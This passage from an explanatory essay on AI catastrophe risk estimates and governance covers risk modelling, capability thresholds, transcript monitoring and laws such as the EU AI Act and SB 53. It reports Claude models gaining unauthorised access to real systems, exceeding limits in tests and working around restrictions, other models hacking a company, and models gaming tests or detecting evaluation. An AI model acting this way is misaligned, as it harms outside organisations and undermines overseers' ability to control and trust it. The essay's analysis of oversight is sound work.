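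His estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes. He concluded that the danger is too probable to count as a case of Pascal's mugging, but that most of the classes don't support a chance above 50%. He described the work as rough and warned that the result for inventions depends heavily on the formula. That result also has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it.

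His range is useful for challenging people at either extreme. Someone who says the probability is one in a million, or 90 per cent, should explain why AI is so unlike everything on his list. But the range is not a credible range in the strict sense, because the evidence doesn't rule out figures outside it.

The third reply came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is low. Yet the essay rejects restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. It recommends policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why those policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

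Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. They chose not to discuss reasons forecasts might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a defensible political principle for deciding who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

### Models of parts of the risk

Some researchers have stopped looking for a single probability covering all AI catastrophes and instead try to calculate narrower risks. SaferAI, a French research organisation, set out a general approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it to hacking in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The modellers first describe a particular kind of attack and break it into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. They then estimate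 how much harm such attacks do without AI. Finally, human experts and AI language models estimate how a given AI score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking skill, would change each part of the risk.

The modellers link these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. A computer draws values from the network many times to produce a range of results. The modellers use these results to estimate how much AI increases expected harm, and which steps contribute most to the increase and to the uncertainty.

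A simplified example shows how the estimates combine. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to $450 million. But if the experts think the new success rate could be anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent, the expected loss ranges from $300 million to $900 million.

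The weakest step in the estimate is converting a test score into a real-world success rate. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) acknowledges that early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement because there are few precedents, and notes that American nuclear regulators use it too. But those regulators also have decades of records on pumps and valves. Using language models as estimators speeds up the work but adds no new observations of how criminals behave.

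For cybercrime, at least, people can compare forecasts with reported losses every year and correct their models. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion, about twice as much as in 2022. The 2026 panel's median expert expects the total to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

Estimates of the risk of deadly misuse rest less on data. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters judged that AI could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. As with the contraceptive pill, a relative risk means little without the absolute one, and here the absolute risk without AI is itself a judgement. Modellers have even less to go on when calculating the chance of losing control of AI. They can list the steps that would lead to it, but nobody has observed how often one step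 leads to the next.

### Which decisions depend on the number

The disagreement can change the decision in the break-even test from the product example. With that test's thresholds of 0.81 and 9.1 per cent, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent would lead to permission, the AI experts' median of 3 per cent to a pilot, and the 12 per cent at the top of the experts' middle range to a ban. The decision can also depend on which average is taken from a single survey, since the 2023 researchers' median of 5 per cent would lead to a pilot and their mean of 16.2 per cent to a ban.

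The real stakes of AI are different, and governments usually consider a particular precaution and seldom have to choose between permitting and banning all AI. A precaution is worth its cost if that cost is less than the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss and by the share of the risk that the precaution removes.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and a government values each life at $1 million. The loss would be $800 trillion. A testing programme that costs $1 billion and removes 1 per cent of the risk breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 0.0125 per cent. A long pause in AI development that costs $1 trillion and removes 10 per cent of the risk breaks even at 1.25 per cent.

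The 2026 panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The testing programme is easily worth its cost at either figure, and even at the sceptics' 0.12 per cent. The pause is worth its cost at 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent, so people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can reasonably disagree about the pause.

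The probability of catastrophe is only one of the disputed numbers in the calculation. If the pause would remove 5 per cent of the risk instead of 10, its break-even probability doubles. If it would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability of catastrophe could justify it. They could be right or wrong about that whether the risk is 30 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Forecasters mostly estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but a government also needs to know how much a policy would change that likelihood.

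Another reader of their essay pointed out that a forecaster who says 3 per cent may already be assuming that companies and governments will take sensible precautions. If so, a government that drops those precautions because the figure is low makes the figure wrong. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. It is hard to define "doing nothing" for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them.

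The case for some precautions doesn't depend on the disputed probability of an AI catastrophe. Better protection for hospitals and power grids could pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals, even if AI never causes a catastrophe. The probability does matter for proposals that require the largest sacrifices. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Stopping would mean giving up medicines and scientific discoveries as well as profits, so its supporters need reason to think both that a catastrophe is much more likely than sceptics believe and that stopping would work.

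## How AI developers and governments act without agreed odds

AI companies release new models every few months, so they and their governments have to act long before forecasters agree on the odds of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In the first edition of their review, published in January 2025, Bengio and colleagues also wrote that after a sudden leap in AI's abilities it might be too late to reduce the risk at all.

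Collingridge described a similar difficulty in 1980, but he worried mainly that technologies become too entrenched to change. Rules can become entrenched too. If a government required a particular safety test for AI models today, companies might still be running it in ten years, long after it had stopped detecting anything useful.

### How a capability threshold works

Many AI companies try to get round the dilemma by asking what a model can do, which they can test, instead of how likely a catastrophe is. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said that extra safeguards must be in place. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, lists what such documents share. The usual procedure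 has five steps:

1. The company describes an ability that would make a catastrophe much easier to cause. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is giving significant help with biological weapons to people who have only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
2. The company tests each new model for that ability. It tries to draw out the model's best performance, because a careless test could make a dangerous model look weak.
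3. It compares the results with the threshold.
4. If the model is clearly below the threshold, the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. Otherwise it adds stronger ones.
5. If the stronger safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

Companies do sometimes take the last step and pause releases. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it had better classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result.

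A company can follow this procedure without estimating how many people would misuse a model. But somebody still has to decide which abilities to list and how much help is too much. A company that sets its threshold at "significant" help has judged that lesser help is tolerable, and that judgement is partly about probability.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model, although it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. In a small trial, people who tried to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon with help from Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every previous model, but concluded that it could not do so for Opus 4. It added classifiers aimed at such weapons and made it harder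 to steal the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards it had planned for models with that capability.

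Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim that their models were safe, as the stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. If they had instead treated the models as safe until someone proved them dangerous, neither would have needed the extra safeguards. This approach was easier to accept because most users never ask about biological weapons, so they lose little when a classifier blocks the subject.

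A variation on the product example shows when safeguards are better than the alternatives. Suppose a model would do 1,000 units of damage if it could help novices. Adding safeguards means losing 1 unit but prevents half the damage, while holding the model back means losing 10 units of benefits but prevents all of it. Releasing the model without safeguards is best if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.2 per cent, holding it back is best if the chance is above 1.8 per cent, and safeguards are best in between. If safeguards prevented 90 per cent of the damage, they would be best from 0.11 to 9 per cent.

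Being unable to rule out a danger is therefore a good reason to add safeguards, but it doesn't show that the safeguards are enough. A company that can't rule out a 0.5 per cent chance of danger may not be able to rule out 5 per cent either. The decision to release then depends on how well the safeguards work, and people who want to misuse a model keep looking for ways around them.

The company also sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Stirling separated the question of who pays for the evidence from that of who has to be persuaded by it. Here the company both pays for the evidence and has to be persuaded by it.

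The method becomes less useful as models improve, because a company that can no longer rule out a danger for any of its models can't use it to decide which ones need more care. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident that a model was below its threshold for automating AI research, and that reaching this conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. It had promised such a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

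### The promises in late 2026

In its early policies, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company dropped this promise in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

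The current policy, in force since July 2026, lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. The first is what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, and is often more demanding. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it promises to stay in line with them in some situations where it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. It can also pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

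Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a related exception that allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

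A company can reasonably argue that it shouldn't stop development without proof that its competitors have stopped, but every company can make the same argument. If they all wait for that proof, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to. They need a rule that binds them all, because better tests can't solve this problem. Anthropic says the best way to apply its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern every relevant developer.

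Anthropic has also replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for a "strong argument" that a model is safe. This is more flexible, but Ord and colleagues showed with particle colliders that the chance of a serious mistake in a safety argument limits how much assurance it can give. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The newest test of the policy came in November 2026. One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is for AI to make two years' normal progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and better methods together normally made AI training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the speed of progress would make it 81 times as effective.

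In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the wording of three versions of the documents for Anthropic's stock market flotation. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

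METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to the full version. It calculated from the figures that AI progress had accelerated 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so little should depend on whether the figure is just above or just below the threshold.

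Acting on expectation is sensible when the evidence arrives late, and a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts it had used. Crossing the threshold also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At that point it mostly plans to watch its own work more closely, for example by keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

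### What testers miss

Capability thresholds depend on tests, which are less reliable when models can tell they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues add that models are exploiting loopholes in tests more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Testers can also mistake a real network for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set up the test wrongly and the models could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's summer incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness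 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a separate evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate of about one in five doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on generally released models. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

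An incident can go unnoticed for months. One of the four unauthorised intrusions happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

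This is reassuring only if the search would have recognised other incidents. The 3/n rule assumes that people notice every harm, but an AI model did much of the searching. Most of the transcripts may also have given the model they recorded no chance to misbehave, and counting those would make the rate look lower than it is. OpenAI has had delays like Anthropic's. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after its models had hacked another company during a test.

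In October 2026 Anthropic published more cases, which it considered much less severe. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four groups, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it had notified each agency.

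Minor incidents are still useful evidence, because researchers can count them and see whether they become rarer as training improves. These counts measure part of the risk, but the rest stays virtual because nobody knows how many small unauthorised actions there would be for each catastrophic one, or whether the two have the same causes.

### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also require companies to produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process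 rules sooner.

They propose 15 measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of the measures in full and five in part. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

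Their main argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and they employ or fund many of the researchers. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than others, and something with a good safety record can still be dangerous. *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart. By the 3/n rule, nine safe flights can't rule out a one in four chance of disaster per flight.

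Casper and colleagues were partly answering a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist then at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors. Bommasani's group wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues object that companies could use this standard to delay regulation, as tobacco firms once did. They call the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. They also complain, fairly, that five of the 17 had industry connections that the article did not disclose, though this doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

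The two sides agree on more than this suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms already observed. It recommends outside evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. Regulators could often respond to incident reports with their existing powers, and the reports would also show where they need new ones.

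People still disagree about how much evidence should justify a costly restriction. The theory of option value gives some support to Bommasani's 2024 position, since a government should be more careful about steps it can't easily reverse. But the theory also applies to irreversible harm from AI, because a government that demands strong evidence before it acts may get that evidence too late. A high standard of evidence is easier to defend for a permanent ban or a new licensing system than for a short delay that a government can lift.

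Casper and colleagues understate the drawbacks of their proposal. When critics call it burdensome, they reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps. That is a good answer for those three companies, but it is less convincing for a new competitor without their compliance staff. Reporting rules can also become hard to change, which is a particular problem if they apply only to models above a fixed amount of computing power and smaller models later become just as capable.

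### Making society harder to hurt

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue instead for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm. For example, governments could improve the detection of epidemics and help hospitals fix weaknesses in their software. They prefer this to limiting who can build powerful AI, partly because such limits concentrate the technology in a few companies, where a single failure could do great damage.

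Resilience is attractive for a virtual risk because much of it is worth having at any credible probability of harm. AI can help build it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its own models found many of them.

But resilience helps less against a harm nobody can recover from. A country can restore its hospitals after a cyberattack, whereas people who had permanently lost control of AI would have no chance to apply what they learned. Resilience also takes time to build, and AI may advance faster. People who worry about these cases want to slow AI down as well as build resilience.

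### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were mainly asking for option value, the ability to decide later whether to slow down. A government that has no way to check what other countries are doing may find that it can't slow down, however strong the evidence becomes.

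Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that autumn. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He proposes a law with five elements, which Parekh summarises:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
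- The government or licensed outsiders would test these models, and could block both their release and their training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that had become more capable without matching improvements in safety could not go ahead.

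The wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) presents this shorter wait as a sign of the competitive pressure on AI companies. During the wait, Anthropic may use the new model for safety and security work but not for making future models more capable. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

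A waiting period is a form of staged deployment, so it should last long enough for problems to appear. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so a wait of 14 or 90 days would have been too short. More time alone might not have helped either, because Anthropic had been searching the wrong set of transcripts. A fixed wait also ends regardless of what the testers have found, so the power to block a model is more important than the length of the wait.

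Some critics think the plan is far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead of slowing down a little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait per generation would then add only 12 weeks in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

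Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it. Merck, by contrast, chose the result that would stop its vaccine trial before it vaccinated the first baby.

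Others distrust the source of the proposal. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has obtained rules that serve its own interests. In September, Karpf (2026) had voiced a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* but drawn a different conclusion. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

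The charge of regulatory capture is plausible, since expensive tests could discourage new rivals and a general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. But the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would escape it. The leading company would also have to wait whenever it built a much more capable model, which could help its rivals catch up. Amodei also opposes blocking stricter state laws and shielding companies from liability for harm just because they followed the federal rules, both of which a company seeking protection would normally want.

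Sacks and Karpf have identified a reason for Congress to write the details itself and to give the power to block models to people who don't depend on the companies, but they have not shown that outside testing is a bad idea.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies that break these rules.

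A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply. Those that sign must define levels of risk in advance, test their models against them, and continue with development or release only if they judge the risk acceptable. This is close to the capability thresholds that companies had already adopted voluntarily, except that a regulator can now question the result.

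California took a lighter approach. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then asked for the expert report that Bommasani helped to write, and in September 2025 he signed a different bill, SB 53. Under SB 53, large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't limit what a model may be able to do.

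| Measure | What triggers it | Who judges the risk | Procedure it most resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company capability thresholds | Tests that can't rule out a dangerous ability | The company | Precaution, with the burden of proof on the developer |
| EU code of practice | A model with systemic risk | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission | Precaution, with monitoring after release |
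| California's SB 53 | A frontier model from a large developer | The company, in public | Gathering evidence |
| The 15 measures of Casper and colleagues | Any frontier system | The company and outside assessors | Gathering evidence before stricter rules |
| Resilience | Nothing in particular | Governments | Choosing what works across the credible range |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Governments, later | Keeping an option open |
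| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | The government or licensed testers | Staged deployment |

SB 53 normally gives a company 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European code gives it between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm. Both deadlines are counted from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that takes seven months to notice one can still report it on time.
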